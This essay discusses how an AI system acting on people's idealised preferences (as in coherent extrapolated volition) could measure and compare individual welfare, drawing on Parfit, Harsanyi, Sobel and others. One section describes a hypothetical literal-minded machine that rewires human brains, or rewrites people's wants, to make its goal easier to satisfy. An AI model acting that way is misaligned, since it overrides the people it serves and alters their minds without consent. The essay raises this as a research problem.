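# Measures of individual welfare for AI systems that act on idealised human preferences

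## Why such an AI system needs a measure of welfare

Some researchers have proposed that a highly capable AI system should act on people's *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would want if they had better information and reasoned better. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013) give an example in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A person wants to drink from the glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. A system that acts on her present preference would hand her the glass, while one that acts on her idealised preferences would work out what she would choose if she knew what was in it, and bring her water.

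Such a system has to judge how well each person's life would go under each of its options. When no option is best for everyone, it also has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Philosophers and economists use *welfare*, or *well-being*, to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. They have long disagreed about what welfare consists in and whether anyone can compare it between people.

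Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* how a machine might work out that a person about to drink bleach would want water instead. The system observes the person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. An accurate model predicts that she will drink the bleach, so prediction alone does not help her. The designers have to separate what she wants for its own sake from what she believes about the world. They then replace her beliefs in the model with the system's more accurate ones and run it again, and it now predicts that she would choose water. Most of the difficulty is in separating her wants from her beliefs. Yudkowsky grants that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy, and that extracting consistent values from it takes more than adding knowledge.

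The bleach case is also easy, because the person is wrong about a single fact and would thank anyone who corrected her. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes two further ways to improve on a person's present view. One is to let her consider more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family, for example, might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. The other is to give her more self-knowledge. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes he acts out of kindness, might change his mind if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. With each such step it becomes less obvious that the result is still the person's own preference, and critics of idealisation start from this doubt.

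The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*. CEV applies the same idea to humanity. The AI would act on what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, had matured further together and "were more the people we wished we were", so far as our wishes then agreed. Yudkowsky intended this as the starting instruction for a machine far more capable than any person. According to Arbital, CEV suits only designers who are extremely confident that they can give a system a complicated goal, and it is a poor choice for a first attempt.

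### Individuals before the group

CEV is a proposal about humanity, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that it may have to begin with the welfare of one person. They call the task of working out what humanity would want Global CEV, and the task of working out what one person would want Personal CEV. They suggest that Global CEV might require at least a partial solution to Personal CEV. If a procedure builds the group's verdict out of its members' verdicts, it first needs a verdict for each member.

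The need for a measure of welfare is clearest in a variant from Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), which shares its main title with Yudkowsky's paper. The system first takes each person separately, corrects her factual errors and follows her preferences through a process of reflection until that process is complete. The extrapolated people then negotiate a single combined set of goals for the machine.

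Yudkowsky's 2004 version combines the stages. Real people change through contact with each other, so he did not want to extrapolate who someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. The model therefore has to include human interaction from the start. Some conflicts might then disappear during the extrapolation, before anyone had to negotiate over them. However, including interaction makes prediction harder, and the result depends on which people interact in the model.

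The 2004 version still depends on individuals. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated *individual* volitions, and he counts both how many people hold a wish and how strongly they hold it. Saying that one person's wish is stronger than another's means comparing the two people. Extrapolating humanity as a whole therefore changes the order of the work, but it still requires a measurement for each person and a way to compare those measurements.

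The system's estimate of a person's welfare can be rough. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a philosopher who *defines* a person's good as what her ideal self would recommend must have a plausible answer for every possible case. An AI designer can use the same procedure as evidence about what is good for the person, and can tolerate some error. This standard is easier to meet, but it leaves open what the procedure is meant to be evidence of.

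### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Theories of welfare fall into three main families. *Preference-satisfaction theories* hold that a person's life goes better the more it satisfies her preferences. If actual preferences count, the bleach drinker gets something good when she drinks, at least with respect to that one preference. A version that counts only idealised preferences avoids this implication and fits naturally with proposals like CEV. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay that approaches ethics through machine design, also concludes that the fulfilment of preferences is the most plausible definition of the good.

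*Hedonism* measures a life by its pleasure and pain. The classic utilitarians named by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, were all hedonists. For a hedonist, drinking bleach is bad because it hurts and because it may deprive the drinker of future pleasures. Her desires, including those she would have had with better information, matter only as evidence of what she will feel.

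*Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, commonly including health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. On this view, a recluse who neither wants friends nor would enjoy them still lacks something of value. Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which begins with life, consciousness, activity, health, strength and various pleasures, and continues for some 25 more items. Arbital argues that even this list is surely incomplete, and that only a study of human minds could complete it.

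The choice between these families matters more when a very powerful machine does the maximising. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine that is far better than people at achieving goals and takes its goals literally. They cite neuroscience according to which pleasure is a kind of gloss that particular brain regions add to a sensation. If the machine's goal were human pleasure, it could restructure human brains to apply the maximum gloss to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. Telling the machine to satisfy people's desires instead does not obviously help. People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so it may be easier to rewire everyone to want to lie on the ground than to build a world that serves the desires they have.

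These thought experiments assume unlimited power and a goal with no safeguards. They illustrate how a measure can track welfare well enough in ordinary life but diverge from it when such a powerful system pursues it. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend idealised preferences as a promising alternative. A system that used them could draw on what people would want after reflection, and would leave room for moral change after its designers had finished. Reflection might also remove contradictions within one person's wishes and bring different people's wishes closer together. For example, if one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, their desires might converge somewhat if both learned that neither exists.

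Idealising preferences may not stop an AI system from rewriting people's wants to make them easier to satisfy. That depends on which preferences the system idealises. If it starts from people's current preferences, most people would presumably object, on reflection, to having their wants rewritten. If it counts whatever preferences people end up with, it can still satisfy them by changing what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm offer the approach as a direction for research and leave open which extrapolation procedure to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge and whether any computer could carry out the procedure.

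### Preferences as numbers

Economists describe what one person wants with a *preference ordering*, a ranking of the options from best to worst that allows ties. A *utility function* puts numbers on the ranking, so that an option the person prefers gets a higher number.

Such numbers can't represent some patterns of choice. Arbital describes someone who picks onion pizza over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. Onion's number would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's, which is impossible. Arbital argues that one can still help this person, for example by offering her all three pizzas at once and seeing which she takes, by working out which she would enjoy most, or by working out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. These methods rely on actual preference, pleasure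 and idealised preference respectively, so choosing between them involves choosing a theory of welfare.

When a person's preferences are consistent and extend to gambles, the numbers can give more information than a ranking. Suppose Ann likes a week in the mountains best, a week at the sea second, and a week at home least, and is indifferent between the sea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of home. If we give home the number 0 and the mountains 1, the sea gets 0.7, because the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. If we instead give home 20 and the mountains 120, the sea gets 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. In general, if *U* represents Ann's preferences, then so does *aU + b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

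Decisions that affect several people call for comparisons between them, and these come in two kinds. A *level comparison* is a claim that one person is better off in one situation than another person is in another. A nurse makes one when she judges that a man with chest pain is worse off than a woman with a sprained wrist. A *unit comparison* is a claim that one person's gain is larger than another person's gain or loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* describes a billionaire with no sympathy for others who walks past a homeless girl in the cold. Most people would like him to buy her a winter coat, and a natural reason is that the coat would raise her welfare far more than paying for it would lower his.

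Economists' usual tests of efficiency do not support that judgement. The purchase is not a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because it leaves the billionaire slightly worse off. It also fails a looser test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, because the girl has nothing to pay him with.

Level and unit comparisons can favour helping different people. The man with chest pain may be worse off than the woman and yet get less relief from the only dose of painkiller in the cupboard. Level comparisons are needed to identify the worst-off person, and unit comparisons to find the largest total gain. Ann's utility function allows neither comparison because it doesn't determine how her numbers relate to anyone else's, so one cannot simply add people's utilities.

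### What the word "utilitarian" leaves open

A designer who tells an AI system to be utilitarian still has to choose a theory of well-being. As defined on the EA Forum, a discussion site, *consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism adds the claim that well-being is the only source of value. Adding hedonism gives hedonistic utilitarianism, while adding a desire-based theory of well-being instead gives preference utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claims that make up classic utilitarianism are logically independent, so a person can accept some of them and reject others.

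*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) argues that consequentialism poses a problem for machine ethics, the field that studies how to get artificial agents to behave morally, because it has many "free variables", settings on which people's intuitions conflict. Its companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), explains that very capable machines would need explicit values because a machine that follows fixed rules for particular situations copes badly with new ones. The paper favours what Gary Drescher (2006) calls a choice machine, which has its own utility function over outcomes and picks the act with the highest expected value. The designers of such a machine have to set every free variable.

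A summary of the argument by pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala, in *Moral Divergence* (2013), on the forum LessWrong, lists several variables that bear on welfare:

- How much does each experience count, on the range from pain to pleasure? Hedonists disagree with each other about this.
- What is a preference? A passing impulse and a settled plan might both qualify, or only the plan.
- Does a preference count as satisfied when the wanted thing happens, or when the person feels that it has? A mother may want her son to thrive abroad and die believing that he did, when in fact he failed.
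- How should the machine compare utilities between people?
- Should it add them up or take the average? If ten people each have a welfare of 5, an eleventh person at 3 raises the total from 50 to 53 and lowers the average from 5 to about 4.8.

According to LessWrong's summary, Shulman and his co-authors reject the reply that the settings hardly matter because rival consequentialist theories recommend roughly the same acts. They say much psychological research traces moral decisions to unconscious intuitions, which people justify afterwards with stated principles. If that is right, human utilitarians agree in practice largely because they share intuitions that are not in their theories, and a machine with only the theory would lack them. The argument needs only the weaker premise that intuition sometimes stops people from following a theory to its end, which would explain why no human hedonist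 has tried to rewire her neighbours to enjoy lying on the ground.

Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. Psychology can show which settings people tend to favour, but when intuitions conflict, the designer still has to choose.

That choice depends on three questions, and each after the first needs some answer to the one before it. The first is what counts as good for a person, which could be what she would want on reflection, what she enjoys, or certain things whatever her attitude to them. The second is how anyone can compare one person's good with another's when the numbers that describe their preferences share neither a zero point nor a unit. The third is how much of this a machine can find out from only what people say and do.

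## What a person wants and what is good for that person

The woman about to drink bleach wanted something bad for her because she had a fact wrong. But philosophers have also described cases in which people are not mistaken about anything, and what they want still differs from what is good for them. In such cases, a system that corrected people's mistakes and then did as they wished might not make their lives go better.

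In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. An *unrestricted* desire theory, which counts all of a person's desires, implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible. His desire was not based on a mistake, so more information would not have removed it.

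Perhaps the trouble is that Parfit never learns of the cure. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, which calls the case "the stranger on the train", holds that a person benefits only if she has the desire and is also aware that what she wanted has come about. *Hidden Desires* instead keeps the standard theory and points out that people also want to know whether their desires are satisfied. Parfit's ignorance frustrates that further desire, which may explain why the cure seems to benefit him so little. But if every satisfied desire counts, it still seems to benefit him somewhat.

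Parfit attributes the problem to the wish being about someone else's life. He strongly wants not to be deceived, and he thinks deception would make his life worse even if he never found out. If awareness were necessary for harm as well as for benefit, a man whose business partner cheated him for thirty years without his knowledge would have lost only money.

### Choosing what is worse for oneself

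Parfit does nothing about his wish, but other people act on such wishes and greatly harm themselves by doing so. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, uses this to object to theories that identify a person's self-interest with what she most wants, all things considered, given complete information. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes his main example. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, and his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he brings about his own death and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, his sons would have done a little less well, while he would have got over his guilt and enjoyed a long and satisfying life. The father knows all this when he decides.

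He seems to have sacrificed himself for his sons, but the theory implies that he did not, because the life he preferred with full information was by definition better for him. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* lists Overvold's three conditions for self-sacrifice: the act is voluntary, the person expects to lose well-being by it, and she correctly sees an alternative that would serve her own interests better. But if a voluntary, informed act is always the one she most wants, and what she most wants is always best for her, nobody can meet all three conditions.

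A system with this measure would record the father's death as a gain to him. It would also overestimate the welfare of generous people. A woman who gives away most of her income would appear to be doing very well because she is getting what she most wants, so a system that gives priority to the badly off would pass her over.

Heathwood thinks the mistake lies in asking the father to rank whole lives. He instead scores each possible life by adding up the desires the person would have and satisfy in it and subtracting those that would go unsatisfied, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose the long life would have had a balance of 60, and the short one has 20 even with the father's great wish for his sons included. The long life is then better for him although he prefers the short one, so self-sacrifice is possible again without excluding any desire because of its subject. But if the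 wish for his sons were strong enough to bring the short life to 70, the theory would imply that he had made no sacrifice. Heathwood acknowledges a worry of this kind, and argues that such cases look much less like sacrifices when they are described correctly.

Parfit had already described a problem for measures that add up satisfied desires. In his example, someone injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. On an additive measure, your life has improved enormously. Ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have creates another problem. People in pain would rather not have the desire to be out of it, so this rule would imply that great pain isn't bad for them.

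Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so this life counts as better for you. But the father's choice was also between whole lives, so a theory that uses global preferences still needs a way to exclude the part of his preference that concerns his sons.

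### Two ways to describe the people one wants to help

People also have wishes about how others should live. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *personal preferences*, which are about what a person does or gets, and *external preferences*, which are about what other people do or get. For example, a woman might want the family next door to keep her religion's dietary rules. She might still want this with full information, but it would be odd to say that her life goes worse each time they cook a forbidden meal out of her sight.

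A benevolent agent could describe the people it wants to help in either of two ways. In a *preference ontology* (an ontology is an account of the basic things a theory deals with), each person has a number for each way the whole world might go, measuring how much an idealised version of her would want it. In a *welfare ontology*, the number measures how good that world would be *for her*. Both can be written as tables with a row for each person and a column for each world, but the rankings are only guaranteed to agree for someone who is entirely selfish. The father would prefer the world in which he dies early to the one in which he lives, but the second is better for him, so his two rows rank those worlds in opposite orders.

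Filling in the two tables also takes different kinds of work. What someone would want under stated conditions is a question of fact, though a very hard one. The welfare table first requires a value judgement about which of her wants, pleasures or achievements are part of her own good.

Suppose an agent can either give a retired nurse a new kitchen or spend the money on a clinic in a country she will never visit. She understands both options and asks for the clinic. An agent working from the preference table pays for the clinic. One working from the welfare table buys the kitchen, because the clinic does nothing for her own life. She may like the kitchen, but she would rather the agent had done what she asked, and helping her this way is somewhat high-handed. In the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik makes a golden-rule argument for satisfying people's preferences. He ultimately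 wants others to satisfy his own preferences, even when that won't make him happier, so he thinks the kindest course is to do the same for them.

The preference table has worse consequences when people wish harm on others. Suppose 10,000 people each mildly want a certain man to suffer, and none of them will ever learn whether he does. If his wish not to suffer counts for 100 and each of theirs for 0.02, their wishes total 200, and an agent that maximises the sum will hurt him even though this improves nobody's experience.

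### Dora and Eli

Affection can distort the sum as well. Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment, which would give Dora 10 units of welfare or Eli 6. No one else cares about Dora, but each of Eli's two parents values his welfare half as much as their own. Assume for now that the units are comparable between people and that the choice doesn't affect how well the parents' own lives go.

| | Treat Dora | Treat Eli |
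|---|---|---|
| Dora's welfare | 10 | 0 |
| Eli's welfare | 0 | 6 |
| His mother's preference | 0 | 3 |
| His father's preference | 0 | 3 |
| **Total welfare** | **10** | **6** |
| **Total of all preferences** | **10** | **12** |

The hospital's system treats Dora if it adds up welfare, but Eli if it adds up preferences. With only one devoted parent, Eli's preference total would be 9 and he would lose. If *n* people each value his welfare at weight *w*, his total is 6(1 + *nw*), which exceeds Dora's 10 when *nw* is greater than two thirds. Dora then loses because she has no family, even though this doesn't reduce her need for the treatment.

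Dworkin calls this *double counting*. He argues that when goods and opportunities are being shared out, each person's right to equal consideration requires others to respect her personal preferences and disregard external ones. A defender of the preference sum can correctly reply that it counts Eli's, his mother's and his father's preferences once each, but it still counts Eli's *welfare* three times, once in full and twice at half weight. The total of 12 is correct as a measure of how strongly people want Eli to have the treatment, but wrong as a measure of how well people fare, because the treatment produces only 6 units of welfare.

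Now suppose the parents' lives are affected. If they would be miserable with Eli untreated, their misery is a loss of their own welfare and also counts in the welfare total. If treating Eli would spare them more than 4 units of misery between them, even the welfare total is higher when he is treated. But in that case, two more people really would be worse off without the treatment.

Eli's parents value his welfare, but people can also value the satisfaction of each other's preferences, which can make the totals much larger. Suppose each member of a couple has 6 units of welfare and also values the other's overall satisfaction at half weight. If *S* is the overall satisfaction of each, then *S* = 6 + 0.5*S*, so *S* = 12. At a weight of 0.9, *S* is 60. At a weight of 1, the equation has no solution, because each person's satisfaction would have to be 6 more than the other's. If satisfaction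 is added up across people, a couple who care strongly about each other could therefore count for more than a whole ward of single patients.

### Counting only self-regarding preferences

The usual remedy is to count only *self-regarding preferences*, meaning preferences about one's own life. This gives the results we wanted for the stranger and for Dora. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, present it as the standard answer to the observation that a preference for giving to charity needn't be about anything that makes the giver better off. They note that exactly which preferences count as self-regarding is a somewhat subtle question, and they set it aside.

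A machine's designers can't ignore the distinction between desires about one's own life and other desires, and rewording a wish can move it from one group to the other. Parfit considers a person who wants her life to be one in which all her desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about. If this wish counts as being about her own life, all the desires that the distinction was meant to exclude count towards her welfare again. Parfit replies that the wish is not really about her own life. When he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Likewise, other people's fortunes can change what is true of someone without changing how her life goes.

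Other cases are harder to classify. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can get no news of his children. On a theory that counts only desires about one's own life, he says, it is not bad for him if an avalanche kills one of them. But if he worked hard to bring them up well and their lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made, he has failed at one of the things he most wanted to do with his life. The theory counts this as bad for him, even though he never learns of it. A system that applied this theory would have to know what went wrong for the children, what caused it, and exactly what the father had been trying to do.

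By the same reasoning, some of the 6 units that the remedy removed may have to be added back for Eli's parents. If they have nursed him for years and getting him well has become the main project of their lives, his recovery is their success as well as his.

According to the abstract of Brandt's *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Overvold instead counts only desires whose satisfaction involves the person being alive at the time. That fits the case of the father with the insurance policy, whose sons go to college after his death. Brandt finds the restriction counterintuitive, and Parfit thinks the desires of the dead should count. If it would be bad for the exile to have failed as a parent without knowing it, Parfit sees no reason why the exile's death should make a difference. But on Parfit's rule, the father in Overvold's example might have succeeded at what he cared about most,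 so it is again unclear how much he sacrificed.

Heathwood objects to any restriction of this kind. If a fan's greatest desire tonight is for her team to win, and it wins, he thinks desire theorists should not deny that something went well for her.

Another problem is that some wishes clearly concern a person's own life but depend on their views about others. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) has a separate heading for personal preferences based on external ones. Suppose a man wants to join a swimming club because it excludes a minority he dislikes. His wish is about where he swims, so it passes the test of concerning his own life.

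### Leaving out hostile preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi, a leading defender of preference utilitarianism, first replaces people's actual preferences with idealised ones. He then excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, even if they survive idealisation. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of his personality.

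This protects the man whom 10,000 strangers want to see suffer, but it does not help Dora, because a parent's love is not hostile. In a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Ng argues for a wider exclusion that would help her. Social evaluation, Ng argues, should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, where it makes a person's preferences diverge from their own welfare. It would still count the parents' distress, but not their concern for Eli as such.

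Harsanyi's rule governs what enters the social total but does not settle what is good for the malicious person himself. Parfit describes someone who, knowing the alternatives, would most prefer a life spent causing as much pain as he can without being caught. A theory based on informed preferences about one's own life implies that this would be the best life for him. Harsanyi could accept that implication and still refuse to help him live that way.

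It is also hard to say which preferences are hostile. Harsanyi says that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests, gave no clear formal criterion for them, but Harsanyi also leaves the problem for another occasion. A woman who wants the driver who killed her brother to go to prison may want justice, revenge or both. Someone who wants a billionaire's income cut may be envious or may think the distribution unfair. Because different motives can lead to the same preference, a system would have to work out the motive. It might get this wrong, and people would have good reason to disguise their motives if they knew the system was assessing them.

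### Whether moral concerns should count

Both Ng's rule and the self-regarding test exclude much of what people care about most. An abolitionist wants nobody to be a slave. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions deep ecologists who want nature left untouched even where no human will ever see it. A system that counted only self-regarding preferences would consider what these people want for their own meals and careers but ignore these convictions. If the purpose of idealising preferences was to respect people's considered judgement, it seems strange to leave such convictions out.

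The objection is a serious one, but it doesn't show that moral concerns belong in the same sum as welfare. The abolitionist objects to what slavery does to the slaves and doesn't claim that it is bad for him. Adding his preference to the total would make the strength of the case against slavery depend on how many people oppose it and how many approve, and most abolitionists would reject that kind of support. A system could instead respect their view by letting people's considered moral opinions influence the rule it follows (how far to favour the worst-off, for example) while leaving them out of its estimate of how anyone's life is going. It would then need a way to settle disagreements about the rule.

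This leaves two designs, the first of which promotes welfare. It treats Dora, records the insured father's death as a loss to him, and needs an account of what in a life is good for the person living it. If that account relies on preferences, it must separate the self-regarding ones from the rest. The design also needs an independent rule about consent. Otherwise it will buy people kitchens when they have asked for clinics, and prevent sacrifices they have a right to make.

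The other design serves all idealised preferences, whatever they are about. It pays for the nurse's clinic and doesn't have to decide which preferences are about a person's own life. But if it simply adds up what people want, it treats Eli. It also has to weigh hostile wishes unless its designers exclude them. Coherent extrapolated volition is closer to this second design, since what humanity would want includes what people would want for one another. In Yudkowsky's version, it matters how many people want something, and three people want Eli to have the treatment, while only Dora wants it to go to her.

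## Preferences under full information and better reasoning

Both designs depend on what a person would prefer under better conditions, so someone has to specify those conditions. Philosophers have tried to do this since the nineteenth century, mostly with *full-information theories*, on which a person's good is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what moves her or could move her, and that her motives improve when she has the facts.

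### Five definitions

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considers defining a man's "future good on the whole" as what he would now desire, on the whole, if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them. Foresight and imagination are separate requirements, since a smoker may know the statistics on lung disease without ever having pictured his own last year with it.

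In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) applies the idea to plans. A person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection on what it would be like to carry out each plan, given all the relevant facts. Suppose a man wants to sail round the world alone and also to see his daughter every week. He might still want both if he were fully informed, but no plan can satisfy both desires, so he would have to decide on reflection which to give up.

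Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, tests desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. The desires that survive are the rational ones. A student who wants to be a surgeon only because his father insisted on it might lose the desire. Brandt limits the information to what is available in the person's own day. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the state of science. Under Brandt's test, a man who drank a radium tonic before anyone knew the danger would have been doing himself good, as long as he still wanted it after reviewing what scientists then believed.

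John Harsanyi's definition, from his chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), counts what a person would prefer if he knew every relevant fact, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care", and was in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice. The conditions on reasoning and frame of mind matter because someone can know all the facts and still choose badly, as a widower may when selling his house in the week after the funeral.

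In Peter Railton's (1986) account, the ideal self forms wishes about the actual self. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and without making cognitive errors or mistakes in choosing means to his ends.

### From wanting to advising

Railton's wording deals with a problem in simply asking what the ideal self wants. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe someone who would like to go to a film. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so has no desire to look them up. We get the right answer if we ask what the informed self would want her to do, given that she doesn't know the times.

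Information can also give the ideal self desires that don't suit the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self might long for a hard problem to work on, but having one wouldn't benefit the actual labourer.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of a man called Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids will help and milk won't, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton thinks people can learn through trial and error to want what is in their interest. Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better, and gradually come to want it whenever he feels unwell.

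Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the informed self an *ideal adviser*. Shemmer points out that the definition leaves out what the adviser should aim at. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but he wants this for his own benefit, so his wish is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. An adviser could likewise want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, which would not show that hard work is good for the actual self.

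The obvious repair, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which is what we were trying to define. Shemmer considers letting the adviser pass on his own desires except those for things the actual person wouldn't enjoy, such as fine wine that her palate can't appreciate. This appeals to pleasure, so it too relies on an idea of what is good for her. A machine's designers could accept the circularity if they only wanted an estimate of her well-being, but they would then have to get the idea of what is good for her from somewhere else.

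### Stipulated states and processes

Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish two ways of arriving at the better-informed self. *Idealising* someone means stipulating a version of her with certain features, such as knowing every logical consequence of her beliefs and thinking infinitely fast. *Extrapolating* means starting from the actual person and asking what she would be like after certain changes or experiences, and the resulting self need not be ideal. Harsanyi and Railton stipulate a state, while Brandt's psychotherapy is a process, and CEV extrapolates.

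Correcting the bleach drinker's beliefs is a short extrapolation, but longer ones require decisions about which changes to allow. Someone who considers more arguments should change her mind because of good ones. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* warns that the things that would change a person's mind might include a rotating pattern of pixels that amounts to hacking her brain. The process therefore needs a standard, one she would endorse, for telling valid arguments from other things that would change her mind. Giving her more self-control also requires deciding which part of her should control which. For example, a man torn between ambition and affection for his family will end up differently depending on which of them the process strengthens.

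On Arbital's account, what is right for a person at a given moment is the result of running the process on her as she actually is then. If a pill would make her want to kill people, taking it would not make killing right, because the process still starts from the mind she had before taking it. This protects the result from tampering, but it also gives her mind at one moment authority over the rest of her life.

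### Sobel's four objections

The philosopher David Sobel set out four objections to full-information theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise these objections and ask whether they also apply to a machine that extrapolates one person's preferences.

The "too many voices" objection starts from the fact that people's outlooks change. If we idealise a woman at 25 and again at 60, the two informed selves may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them as the authority looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading one off against the other. Anyone who thinks that full information would make them agree needs to argue for that.

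Two more objections concern how the ideal self gets her information. Sobel argues that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them. A description of life in a closed religious village, however long, would not convey what it is like to have no doubts. The ideal self might therefore live each possible life in turn. But once she has spent forty years in a city, she can't live in the village as someone who has never left it. Sobel thinks the best reply for a defender of the theory is that the ideal self has amnesia between lives. She lives one life, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and recovers all her memories at the end.

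She then has to judge the lives, and Sobel doubts that she can. She remembers the village as someone who has also been a soldier, a banker and a drunk. Her standpoint may be so unlike the villager's that she can no longer tell how good the village life was.

Recovering all those memories might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that the ideal self stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go mad. In that case, no suitable adviser exists.

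The ideal self might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Having known a much better life, she might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Her judgement would reflect how much she would lose by living that ordinary life, which might still be perfectly good.

In his comment on the essay, Yudkowsky suggests that this last objection depends on people's known tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, typically by a factor of about 2 to 2.5. This tendency makes their choices inconsistent, so a system would have to correct for it anyway before extracting coherent preferences. The corrected adviser would evaluate outcomes instead of losses, and would accurately model how the actual person experiences her life, including her pleasure in small improvements.

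The pseudonymous writer gwern, who reconstructs Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, goes further and dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphism, since a computer program need not have a breakdown when it compares a thousand lives. This is a fair reply if the adviser is a machine. It is a weaker defence of the original theory, in which the adviser was supposed to be the person herself, because each human limitation we remove to make her a better judge also weakens her claim to speak for the person she started as.

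### Whether one perspective can hold it all

Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an adviser with different emotional capacities may fail to make the connection. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults and has little empathy. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and might therefore urge her to be gentler. But she may have no reason to care, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want her to.

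Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate every life. A person can compare liquorice ice cream with peach using the tastes she already has, but a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a certain kind of person. An adviser able to appreciate both fully would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

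Norlin replies that Rosati shows the idea is troublesome but not that it is impossible. He also suggests that she might accept a more modest theory, in which full information means everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati also complains that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so cannot guide someone deciding what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu responds that personal ideals are part of a person's motivational system. A blunt woman who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser. Shemmer reports that Rosati allows that an adviser can have authority without being, in the ordinary sense, the same person as the one advised, as long as the advice addresses the concerns that led that person to seek a better-informed view.

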